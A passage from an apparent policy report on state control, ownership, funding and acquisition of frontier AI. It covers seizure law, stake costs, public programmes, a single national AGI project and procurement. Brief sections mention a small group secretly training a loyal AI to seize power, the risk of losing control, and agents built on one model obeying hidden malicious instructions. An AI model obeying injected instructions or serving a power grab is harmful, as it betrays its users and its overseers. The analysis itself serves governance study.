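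The first concerns who may order it. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman told his commerce secretary to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, holding that neither a statute nor the president's own constitutional powers authorised the seizure. Later courts have followed Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion most. Under it, presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will.

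An order to seize an AI developer would therefore need a statute. The Defense Production Act once contained a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. A section of the conscription law still allows the president to take over a plant, in return for fair payment, if it refuses an order for the armed forces. The section's drafters had factories in mind, and a court might not apply it to a laboratory's model. Export controls avoid the *Youngstown* problem only to the extent that the export statute authorizes what officials do.

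The other limit is the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without "just compensation", normally the property's market value at the time. Shares and buildings clearly count as property. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets do too, and model weights would probably qualify. A government that copied the weights and left the company its own copy could still owe a great deal, because much of their value comes from nobody else having them.

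A government seldom has to compensate a company for rules that only reduce the company's value. Under *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), courts weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing and the character of the government's action. A temporary halt like that of June 2026 would rarely qualify for compensation. A government therefore has a financial reason to control a developer through orders and conditions, which usually require no payment, rather than take ownership, which requires paying the full market price.

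Other legal systems give governments more room to limit compensation. When Britain nationalised the failing bank Northern Rock in 2008, Parliament told the valuer to assume that the bank had no public support. He valued the shares at zero, and British and European judges upheld the result, though a zero valuation would be much harder to reach for a thriving AI developer.

### What a leading developer would cost

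A government could acquire a stake in a developer worth $1 trillion, twice the value that investors put on OpenAI in a share sale in October 2025, by buying existing shares from their owners or new shares from the company. Buyers usually pay more than the market price for control, and the table assumes a 30% premium. New shares making up a fraction *s* of the enlarged company would cost $1 trillion × *s* / (1 − *s*), because the government's money adds to the company's value.

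| Share acquired | Existing shares at market price | Existing shares with a 30% premium | New shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50 billion | No premium needed | $53 billion |
| 50% | $500 billion | $650 billion | $1 trillion |
| 100% | $1 trillion | $1.3 trillion | Not possible |

The 5% stake would cost about as much as the whole semiconductor programme Congress approved in 2022, and nearly six times as much as the Intel stake. Borrowing $1.3 trillion at 4% to buy the whole company would cost the Treasury $52 billion a year in interest. By comparison, the developer in the earlier example on fines, with $50 billion in sales and a 20% profit margin, earns $10 billion a year. At such prices, investors are paying mostly for expected growth, which may not come.

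A government that owned half of an AI company's shares might still not control it. OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the company's board, and a trust with no financial stake can choose most of Anthropic's directors. The government would have to change those arrangements as well. Staff may also resign soon after a takeover. A model's weights lose value quickly as newer models appear, so a state that took the weights but lost the researchers would own a leading model for perhaps a year.

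Congress might try to get shares without paying for them by imposing a tax that companies pay in stock. The compensation rule doesn't generally apply to taxes. But a levy of half the shares of a few chosen companies would look much more like a taking to a court, and its defenders would also have to show that the Constitution's rules on taxing property allowed it.

### Whether the state should own developers

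Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50% public stake. One argument for public ownership is that AI may shift a large part of national income from wages to the owners of a few companies. The public has a claim on the gains because it paid for much of the early research and would be harmed by a catastrophe. Shares also rise in value with the company, and they are harder to avoid than a profit tax, which a firm can escape by moving its profits abroad. If the goal is to distribute the gains, the state needs dividends but not votes, and it could buy small stakes in many companies to avoid betting on one.

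Others want state ownership for the control it gives. An owner can see test results that a regulator would have to demand, and can delay a release without proving a breach of the law. A state that owned every leading laboratory could also stop them from racing one another. Owning half of one company would achieve much less, since the others would keep racing.

A state with a large stake in a developer profits from the behaviour it is supposed to restrain. In the earlier example, a month's delay for a safety evaluation cost the developer $0.83 billion in profit. A government with half the shares would bear about $0.42 billion of that, and would lose more if the share price fell. It would also be tempted to favour its own company when awarding contracts, granting export licences and allocating electricity. Norway reduces this problem by having one ministry hold the state's 67% stake in the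 oil company Equinor while a separate authority regulates offshore safety. That works in a country with strong independent agencies, but the American agencies that would have to police a state-owned developer answer to the same president who would control its shares.

Public ownership has not always made money either. The US Treasury took about 61% of General Motors in the 2009 rescue and had lost roughly $11 billion by the time it sold its last shares in 2013. That loss is a reason not to count on future AI dividends as public income, though it doesn't show that the rescue was a mistake, because the Treasury bought the shares to save jobs and suppliers.

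Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to state control on broader grounds. He defends "permissionless innovation", the principle that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone can show serious harm. He argues that government control of advanced computing would slow useful work and concentrate power in the hands of officials. Judge Lin's finding of retaliation supports his concern about officials' power, since the government in that case was only a customer of the company. But private ownership also concentrates power. Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and voters cannot remove their directors. Thierer's principle also gives little guidance when the first serious harm might be a catastrophe.

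Soft nationalisation, in which a government gains more control over AI companies but leaves them privately owned, may be more likely than a government buying them. In *Soft Nationalization*, Cheng and Katzke (2024) expect the US government to combine many partial measures as its security concerns increase, because full nationalisation would be expensive, legally difficult and disruptive. Much of what happened in 2026 fits that prediction. By the summer, officials had early access to Anthropic's models, a say in which organisations received Mythos 5 and a claim on some of the company's computing power, although the Treasury had not bought any shares.

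Relying on letters, exemptions and voluntary commitments keeps the companies' staff, investors and competition in place, and officials can adjust the terms as they learn. But it is less accountable than buying a company, which requires Congress to vote the money and makes it clear who is in charge. A company may accept terms that a court would reject, because fighting them would take months and its product would be switched off in the meantime. A statute could keep most of the speed while limiting the abuse. For example, it might let officials stop a model for two weeks on written grounds and require them to persuade a judge before extending the order.

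## Public research funding and state-run AI projects

Governments can also influence AI by paying for research, without giving orders to a developer or buying its shares. They do this in four main ways, which give the state different amounts of control.

| Form | What the money buys | Who directs the work | Who owns the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | Salaries, equipment and computing time for a particular project | The researchers, within a topic the funder has chosen | Usually the university or company |
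| Shared public compute | Machines, data and support staff for many teams | Each team, once the operator has approved its application | Usually each team |
| Public laboratories and models | Permanent staff and machines | The laboratory's managers, under an agency or consortium | The laboratory or the state, which may publish the model |
| A single national project | Most of a country's best AI researchers and chips | One leadership that the government appoints | The state, which would probably keep the model secret |

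In the United States, the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities and companies keep the patents on most inventions they make with federal grants. The public may therefore pay for a discovery and later pay again for the product. A public laboratory can avoid this by publishing its model, but it then loses control over who uses the model.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 and compared it with the Manhattan Project, the wartime atomic bomb programme. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), directs the Energy Department to connect federal supercomputers, scientific datasets and AI models in one platform. Scientists would use it to train models for particular fields and to build AI agents that test hypotheses. The order doesn't call for a general-purpose model to rival those of the frontier developers. It leaves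 open who will own the discoveries, and the energy secretary is to write policies on patents, licences and trade secrets.

The Genesis Mission combines grants, shared machines and public laboratories. In July 2026 the Department of Energy selected 278 projects, of which universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M*. By October the first-year total had reached 297 projects, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). That month the department awarded $159 million to 12 larger projects, an average of about $13 million each. It also announced $96 million for early-career researchers, according to Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026).

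ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* reports that one of the larger projects, at the physics laboratory Fermilab, aims to cut the time needed to design specialised chips from months to minutes. Another, at Northeastern University, is developing an automated assistant that could save hundreds of research hours a year at a rare-isotope facility. It is too early to know whether either will succeed. The Genesis Mission is meant to double scientific productivity within a decade, which would require growth of about 7% a year, but scientists have no agreed way to measure productivity.

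About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would limit Genesis work in three offices to about $468 million. A temporary measure keeps the department at last year's funding levels until 11 December.

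Some of the $5 billion may replace other research spending. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that the White House expects total federal research funding to fall in 2027. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, reports that Darío Gil, who runs the Genesis Mission, denies that his office is diverting money from other science. If agencies do pay for Genesis out of existing budgets, the loss of research they would otherwise have funded will offset some of its benefits.

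### Shared computers for American researchers

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers and students computing time, data and models that many could not afford. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US agency that funds university research, started it as a pilot in January 2024. NAIRR has since supported more than 800 projects, with help from over 25 private partners, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. A new centre in San Diego will run the resource, but Congress has not made NAIRR permanent.

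The NSF is also offering $100 million for up to ten regional computing hubs, or roughly $10 million per hub. The money will pay for coordination, staff and training, while states, universities, companies and philanthropists must provide most of the machines. The NSF separately announced another $83 million for systems that help researchers find and share scientific data.

According to FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*, Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official, accepts that rising costs will shut the agency out of the most powerful systems. She wants a wide range of researchers to have access to systems just below that level. If researchers fall too far behind, they won't be able to show that a new idea also works at the largest scale.

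### Programmes in Europe, China and India

The EU has concentrated on shared computing facilities. It has chosen 19 "AI factories", centres where researchers and start-ups can use public supercomputers and get expert help. The EU and its member states are spending about €10 billion on these centres and their supercomputers between 2021 and 2027. The European Commission also wants to raise €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. It offers to pay up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment if the host countries contribute at least as much, and expects private investors to supply most of the rest. If each chip matched an H100, five gigafactories would hold about 3% of the world's current AI computing power. At the recent rate of growth, that share would fall below 1% within a year.

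European teams have used public supercomputers to train models in many languages. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) argue in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that this divided the available computing time among so many projects that none could build a frontier model. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 institutions, now has more than 10 million hours of processor time on four large European systems. It has so far released mostly small models, which Tan and colleagues call unremarkable compared with those of leading open-weight developers such as DeepSeek.

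China's largest public programmes are investment funds. In January 2025 state investors set up a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion). A separate fund for the chip industry, launched in 2024, has 344 billion yuan ($47 billion). Fund managers choose which companies to invest in. The companies keep their technology, and the state owns some of their shares. In 2025, for example, state funds from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Zhipu, a leading open-weight developer. It is hard to tell how much these funds have achieved, because private money also built much of the industry, including DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund.

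India's government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. The largest share goes to computing power. By late 2025 the mission had made more than 38,000 processors available, at a subsidised price of less than a dollar an hour. It also gives processor time to companies that build models for Indian languages. One of them, the Bengaluru start-up Sarvam, presented a model with 105 billion parameters in February 2026.

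The UK has a small programme for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Its AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. Other public bodies, charities and companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, have since contributed. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, and its first 60 projects, in eight countries, had been selected.

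### How much public money can change

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to figures the Financial Times compiled after their first-quarter results. That is almost $2 billion a day. The table shows how long they would take to invest as much as each public programme.

| Programme | Sum | Time the four companies need to invest as much |
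|---|---|---|
| UK Alignment Project | £27 million | 26 minutes |
| NSF regional hubs | $100 million | 1.2 hours |
| IndiaAI Mission | $1.25 billion over five years | 15 hours |
| Genesis Mission, federal commitments | More than $5 billion | 2.5 days |
| China's national AI fund | 60 billion yuan | 4 days |
| EU gigafactories | €20 billion, including private money | 12 days |

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.4% of US output in their most expensive year, according to the Congressional Research Service. The same share today would be about $128 billion. The four companies' planned spending equals about 2.3% of US output, although some of it is for projects that are abroad or have little to do with AI. Even if the US government spent as large a share of output on AI as it did on Apollo, it would invest less than a fifth as much as these companies. To build a frontier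 model, it would probably have to hire the companies or take them over.

Public money can achieve much more in areas that companies neglect. Another $100 million would add about 0.01% to the four companies' investment, but would nearly quadruple the Alignment Project's funding. Companies have little reason to pay for work whose benefits they cannot keep to themselves, such as tidying shared scientific datasets or developing safety methods that rivals can copy. The Genesis Mission's teams have already prepared hundreds of datasets, and Gil says that much more of this work remains. Public funding can also train researchers who don't depend on a developer for their salary or for access to its models.

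More funding does not quickly increase the number of experienced researchers. If a government doubles its grants while the number of qualified people stays the same, much of the increase may go into higher salaries. Frontier developers can usually pay more than universities. Long-term posts and student fellowships may therefore achieve more than a large one-year programme.

### Paying for safety research

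A funder can favour safety research by limiting a call for proposals to safety topics, reserving time on publicly funded computers for such work, or paying other teams to check published results. It can also ask applicants how their work might make AI systems more powerful, and reject projects where that effect looks larger than the gain in safety.

Critics object that nobody can separate safety research from research that makes AI more capable. Their best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, partly as a way to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used the method to make ChatGPT follow instructions, which helped turn a text generator into a popular product. A grant for this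 safety research would also have helped companies competing to sell AI.

Measuring safety is difficult for a similar reason. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that scores on many safety tests rise with a model's general ability, so a project could appear to improve safety merely by building a more capable model. A funder can reduce this problem by requiring comparisons between models of similar ability. If a method makes a model less likely to deceive its users than an equally capable model, the improvement is less likely to come from general ability.

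The objection is weaker for research on detecting deception, protecting model weights or testing for dangerous skills, which does less to improve a product than research on following instructions. Such safety research can still speed up development if a company was holding back a model only because it lacked those safeguards. If companies would release the model anyway, better safeguards are a clear gain.

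### Whether to build one national project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), as Hastings-Woodhouse notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people in all kinds of intellectual work. The commission proposed long-term contracts for leading AI and cloud companies and priority access to supplies. It did not specify whether private laboratories would merge into one.

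Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined that stronger proposal in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note they describe as rough. A single project would remove most of the competition between Western companies, which can push them to neglect safety. But teams within the project might still race each other, and regulation could slow separate companies without merging them. Competition also has some safety benefits, since rivals examine each other's models and may publish safety research to look more responsible.

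Having fewer projects could also lower the overall risk. If four independent projects each had a 5% chance of losing control of a dangerous system, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%. A single project would be safer as long as its own risk stayed below that figure. In practice, the advantage of a single project would be smaller, because companies use similar methods and would probably make similar mistakes.

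The effect on competition with China is harder to predict. If the United States pooled its chips and lengthened its lead, it could pause for longer when its systems became dangerous. For example, extending a seven-month lead to 12 months would give it about five more months for safety work before China caught up. But China might respond by pooling its own chips, stealing the model or blockading Taiwan. Growing bureaucracy might also slow the American project. And a government that had justified the project as a race against China might find it politically difficult to pause.

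A single project could improve security, because it would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the intelligence agencies. Hastings-Woodhouse cites research by RAND, a policy institute, which found that private companies may be unable on their own to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. The government could, however, help several companies or require them to meet strict standards. One large project would also be a more attractive target. The original Manhattan Project was highly secret, yet Soviet spies at Los Alamos passed on details of the bomb's design. Forethought suggests that centralisation might do more to keep the technology from terrorists and smaller states than from China.

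Hadshar and Davidson mainly worry about the concentration of power. With no Western competitor, a centralised project would have less reason to sell its best systems widely, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose abuse. A small group might secretly train a system to be loyal to it and use that system to seize power. Congress could require the project to let many companies sell its services, and could limit its lobbying and media investments. But a government could withdraw these rules more easily than it could recreate a competitive industry. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that centralisation would do more harm than good.

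Barnett and Scher reach a similar conclusion, mainly because of other dangers. They rate misuse as a low risk under a US national project and a high risk under today's light regulation, because a single project could limit the spread of powerful models. But they think the project would raise the risks of war and of a permanent harmful regime from medium to high, while the risk of losing control would stay high.

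### Safeguards inside a national project

Hastings-Woodhouse draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance to ask how to make a central US AGI project less dangerous. She takes no position on whether the United States should build one. She wants the project's leaders to keep assessing how difficult alignment is, to remain able to abandon the race, and to plan from the start for what they would do with AGI.

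Technical staff would have to report to the leadership at regular intervals. They would also have to report whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability or effective compute, a measure of computing power that also counts better algorithms, grew by a set amount. OpenAI's framework set that amount at a doubling, Anthropic's at a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at a sixfold increase. A hundredfold increase in effective compute would therefore trigger six reports under OpenAI's rule, three under Anthropic's and two under Google DeepMind's. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a US system for sending urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

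Under her plan, the technical staff or the leadership could order an emergency pause. At planned checkpoints, the project would have to show that it was safe before continuing. A board of technical experts, with powers granted by Congress, would decide whether the project could train a new model or give a system more access. Separate teams would audit the project, estimate the chance of catastrophe, and prepare for theft of the model weights or an attempted power grab by insiders. Other staff would work on ways to verify international limits on AI.

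These measures would make it harder for the leadership to overlook a warning, but would do less to restrain a president who wanted to ignore one. The board would need its own budget, secure terms of office and access to the courts, and even then it would have to resist strong pressure not to lose the race. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would make a very powerful project obey its checks and balances, and have not seen a plan that comes close to answering that question. A project run jointly by several governments, the subject of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), might spread that power more widely.

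### Public AI as an alternative to regulation

Supporters of "public AI" want governments to provide AI services without taking over all frontier AI development. *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) defines public AI as publicly accessible models that public bodies fund, provide and govern. A government could offer a chatbot that competes with private ones, create a national AI agency similar to a health service, or support organisations that, like libraries, help people use many models.

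Vincent and colleagues argue that officials who build and run AI systems gain practical knowledge they could not get from writing rules. This would ease the shortage of expertise described in the section on regulation. A public service could also set a minimum standard for private ones and give citizens a say in how a model works. Tan and colleagues add that publishing weights does not make AI available to everyone, because most people cannot afford the machines to run a large model. They want public money to pay for running models as well as training them. Switzerland's public universities, for instance, built the open model Apertus, and a non-profit offers free access to it on donated computers.

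But public models may struggle to attract users. The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. By the formula used earlier, that took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, nearly twice the compute behind DeepSeek-V3, yet Apertus is less capable. Its developers had other priorities, including respecting websites' refusal to let AI companies use their content. Tan and colleagues report that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had 6 million downloads a month in early 2026, compared with 170,000 for OLMo 3 7B, a non-profit model. But an audio model from LAION, a German non-profit that uses public supercomputers, had 14 million. Public money therefore seems more likely to produce a popular model in a specialised field than a rival to the leading chatbots.

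Other critics expect a public service to be slow, wasteful or captured by the firms that supply it. Tan and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations that promote public AI, answer that public institutions also produced GPS and the Hubble Space Telescope, and that governments could attach better conditions to the money they already spend on AI. These examples show that public projects can succeed, but Tan and colleagues don't estimate how often they do.

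Public AI also does not stop a private developer from training a dangerous model, so it cannot replace safety rules. It may add to the danger if a public body publishes the weights of a highly capable system. Vincent and colleagues accept that transparency can conflict with safety and suggest different degrees of openness. For a dangerous model, a government could keep the weights private and let approved researchers use the model under supervision on government computers.

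## How states acquire AI capability for their own use

Public laboratories rarely build models as good as the best private ones, so a government that wants frontier AI for its military, intelligence agencies or tax authority usually has to get it from someone else. It can buy access, host foreign-built data centres, adopt open-weight models, recruit experts or steal the technology.

| Route | What the state ends up holding | Who can withdraw it |
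|---|---|---|
| Buying from a developer | Access to a model, sometimes a copy on government servers | The developer, or the developer's own government |
| Hosting foreign-built data centres | Chips and buildings on its territory | The chips' country of origin, which can refuse new chips or restrict how operators use old ones |
| Adopting open-weight models | The weights | Nobody, though the developer can stop publishing new versions |
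| Recruiting people | Knowledge | The people themselves, or a home country that stops them from leaving |
| Theft and copying | Weights, designs or a model's outputs | Nobody, though the victim can prevent further losses |

### Buying from developers

In June 2025 the US Defense Department awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. On 14 July it awarded Anthropic, Google and xAI up to $200 million each to develop AI agents for a range of military tasks, according to Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*. The total reaches $800 million only if the department uses all its options, according to Breaking Defense (2025). For a developer with $50 billion in sales, $200 million is 0.4% of a year's revenue, but the contracts can also lead to further business. When xAI announced its contract, it also made its products available to every federal agency, according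 to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025).

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, opened in December 2025. By July 2026 it had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*), although these totals don't show how often people use it. The portal already offered Google's Gemini, and it added Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

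Classified work runs on separate networks. The US military used Claude during the Iran conflict and in an operation against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. It accessed Claude largely through Maven, a Palantir system that combines satellite images and other intelligence for commanders. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling of its Maven contract to nearly $1.3 billion.

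After its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon signed agreements with eight other suppliers for its classified networks: OpenAI, Oracle, Amazon, SpaceX, Google, Nvidia, Reflection and Microsoft (Edwards, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*, 2026). By September, six months after the order to remove Claude, about 90% of classified work had moved off it (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, said that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the dispute, because the leading developer changes so often.

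A government can also buy a leading model and get little out of it. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil could not connect to other software or to an inbox.

China's armed forces buy AI from many suppliers too. Researchers at CSET studied almost 3,000 AI-related contracts the military awarded in 2023 and 2024 and found more than 1,500 winners, including many young private companies with no history of defence work.

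### What a large buyer can demand

A government can require things by contract that no law requires. In the mid-1980s, the US General Services Administration ordered 5,000 Ford cars with airbags, which few manufacturers then offered. The order guaranteed Ford a first market for airbags, and private buyers could then choose them as well. An agency buying AI could require outside testing, better protection of model weights or prompt reports of security breaches. If a developer finds one version of its product cheaper to maintain than two, its other customers get the same improvements.

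A government's purchases are less effective at changing the AI products the public uses when the government is a large enough buyer to justify its own version. Anthropic made a military version of Claude, so changes for the Pentagon did not have to reach the public. A small country's order may be too small to justify any redesign.

Buyers can also use contracts to weaken restrictions or pursue political aims. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and in July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that were "ideologically neutral". TechSpot reports that several of the eight new suppliers have said the military won't use their technology for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Such statements protect people only if the contracts contain the same limits and someone can check how the military uses the models.

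### The Gulf states' deals

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have energy, land and money but need American chips. In November 2025 the US government allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. A GB300 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so each allowance equals roughly 88,000 H100s, or 0.5% of the world's AI computing power. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements, which the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged Washington to publish.

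The UAE received its first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips in May 2026. Its ambassador in Washington said the country was "not hedging" between suppliers, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026). The chips are for a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. One gigawatt of the campus will be Stargate UAE, a cluster that G42 is developing with OpenAI and Oracle. In late October, the cluster's first 200 megawatts were still due to start operating in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*.

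In July 2026 the United States let UAE government agencies, two Emirati companies (G42 and its affiliate Core42) and specified American companies receive advanced chips in the UAE without a licence. The two Emirati companies must become American by 6 April 2027 or apply again, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The UAE's plan for national control of AI therefore depends on two companies that may have to become American. Other buyers in the country still need licences under the November chip rule, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

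Critics doubt that the UAE has earned this trust. Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the UAE is the only country in its new export category that belongs to none of the multilateral export-control groups. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the Emirati royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49% of a Trump family cryptocurrency company, and cited reported concerns that technology could reach China. The Commerce Department points to the UAE's export controls and to the American official stationed there to monitor trade.

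Saudi Arabia has bought far fewer chips than it has announced. Humain, which belongs to the Saudi sovereign wealth fund and the state oil company, said in November 2025 that it planned to buy 600,000 from Nvidia, according to Business Recorder. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that the expanded agreement of October 2026 covers about 27,000, subject to final contracts, with 6,000 due by the end of the year and the rest from mid-2027. An unnamed American customer will use 50 of the plan's 84 megawatts. Humain wants to depend less on its owners' money, and EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) reports that it plans to sign up customers first and use their contracts to attract outside finance. Renting capacity to foreign customers leaves less for Saudi use.

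A host government could seize the machines in a crisis, so it has more control over them than over a foreign online service. But it would still need spare parts, software updates and, within about five years, new chips. The November rule can also require American permission for a new use of chips already installed, according to National Law Review. War is another risk. In October 2026 a Houthi attack on Riyadh's airport killed at least 13 people. Companies in the UAE are considering several smaller sites instead of a few giant ones, according to The National's *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war* (2026).

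### National models in South Korea, India and China

South Korea is seeking both AI chips and domestically developed models. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply the country with more than 260,000 processors, about 50,000 of them for government programmes and the rest for companies such as Samsung and Hyundai. The government also runs a contest for national models, whose entrants must train their models from scratch. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver, the country's largest internet company, because part of Naver's model used weights from Alibaba, a Chinese developer. Training from scratch avoids dependence on foreign weights, but South Korea still depends on American chips.

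India's subsidised pool of 38,000 processors is small compared with the hundreds of thousands that a single leading developer uses. Experts told the Financial Express (*Anthropic curbs revive sovereign AI debate*) that closing the gap would take tens of billions of dollars and years of political support.

China has gone furthest, since it is also trying to replace foreign chips with its own. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told state-funded data centres to stop using foreign AI chips. That protects those centres from American export controls, but Huawei and its domestic competitors can't yet supply enough chips to replace Nvidia's.

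### Adopting open-weight models

Any state can download an open-weight model and keep using it even if relations with the developer's country collapse. Running the model takes much less hardware than training it. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at eight bits each. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of GPU memory, enough to hold the model and serve a small office. An entire civil service would need many of these servers.

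The Pentagon has also turned to open models. Its agreement with Nvidia centres on the company's Nemotron models, which staff can inspect and adapt for particular tasks.

A state can build tools for its own use on an open-weight model from a rival country. In 2024, researchers linked to China's armed forces described a military intelligence tool they had built on a Llama model from Meta. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company could not take the copy back. Governments that adopt a foreign model also take on security risks. American government testers found in 2025 that agents built on a DeepSeek model were about 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. Inspecting the weights doesn't reliably reveal such weaknesses, so an agency has to test the model in the system where it will be used.

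### Recruiting people

MacroPolo, a former think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, tracked where researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had studied and worked. In 2022, 47% of the top fifth of researchers had earned their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. Three years earlier, 59% had worked in the United States and 11% in China. Chinese universities were training more of the best researchers, and more of those researchers were staying to work in China.

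Chinese AI researchers already in America have mostly stayed. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who were working at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still there in 2025. China can also build strong teams without them. Scholars at Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the backgrounds of DeepSeek researchers and found that more than half had never studied or worked abroad.

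American visa policy has become more restrictive. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, the main route for skilled foreign workers, when the applicant is outside the country. A frontier developer that pays a researcher $1 million a year can afford the fee, but at a university it may exceed a junior researcher's annual salary. In October 2025 China opened a visa for young scientists and engineers that requires no job offer.

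The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen since 2017, and the Stanford HAI figures given earlier imply that about half of that fall happened before the latest year. The new restrictions therefore cannot explain all of it, though they may have contributed to the sudden drop in that year. There is better evidence on where the work goes. The economist Britta Glennon found that American multinationals hired roughly 0.4 people abroad for every H-1B application that the government rejected, and that the most international firms hired about 0.9. A visa restriction can therefore move research to another country without reducing the total amount.

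Recruits bring practical knowledge that published papers leave out, but they can resign, and their home country may try to stop them from leaving. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

### Theft and copying

A thief who copies a model's weights avoids the whole cost of training. The weights of DeepSeek-V3 would fit on a portable drive. Documented thefts, however, have mostly involved designs and methods. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied more than 1,000 confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while working to start a company in China.

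Distillation means training a model on a better model's answers, so it doesn't require breaking into the other developer's systems. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 requests aimed at Gemini's reasoning. A congressional committee on China had concluded in 2025 that DeepSeek very probably distilled American models. Outsiders cannot easily check the companies' counts, which come from their own records. The accused developers are private companies, so distillation may give the Chinese state a better domestic supplier even if no official ordered it.

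If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of DeepSeek-V3's training data. At $15 per million tokens, they would cost $480,000. This is far too little text to replace the main stage of training, but it could improve an existing model, especially at reasoning and using software tools. Developers can close suspicious accounts and limit what their models reveal, but they cannot retrieve answers the models have already given.

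### The case for self-sufficiency and its cost

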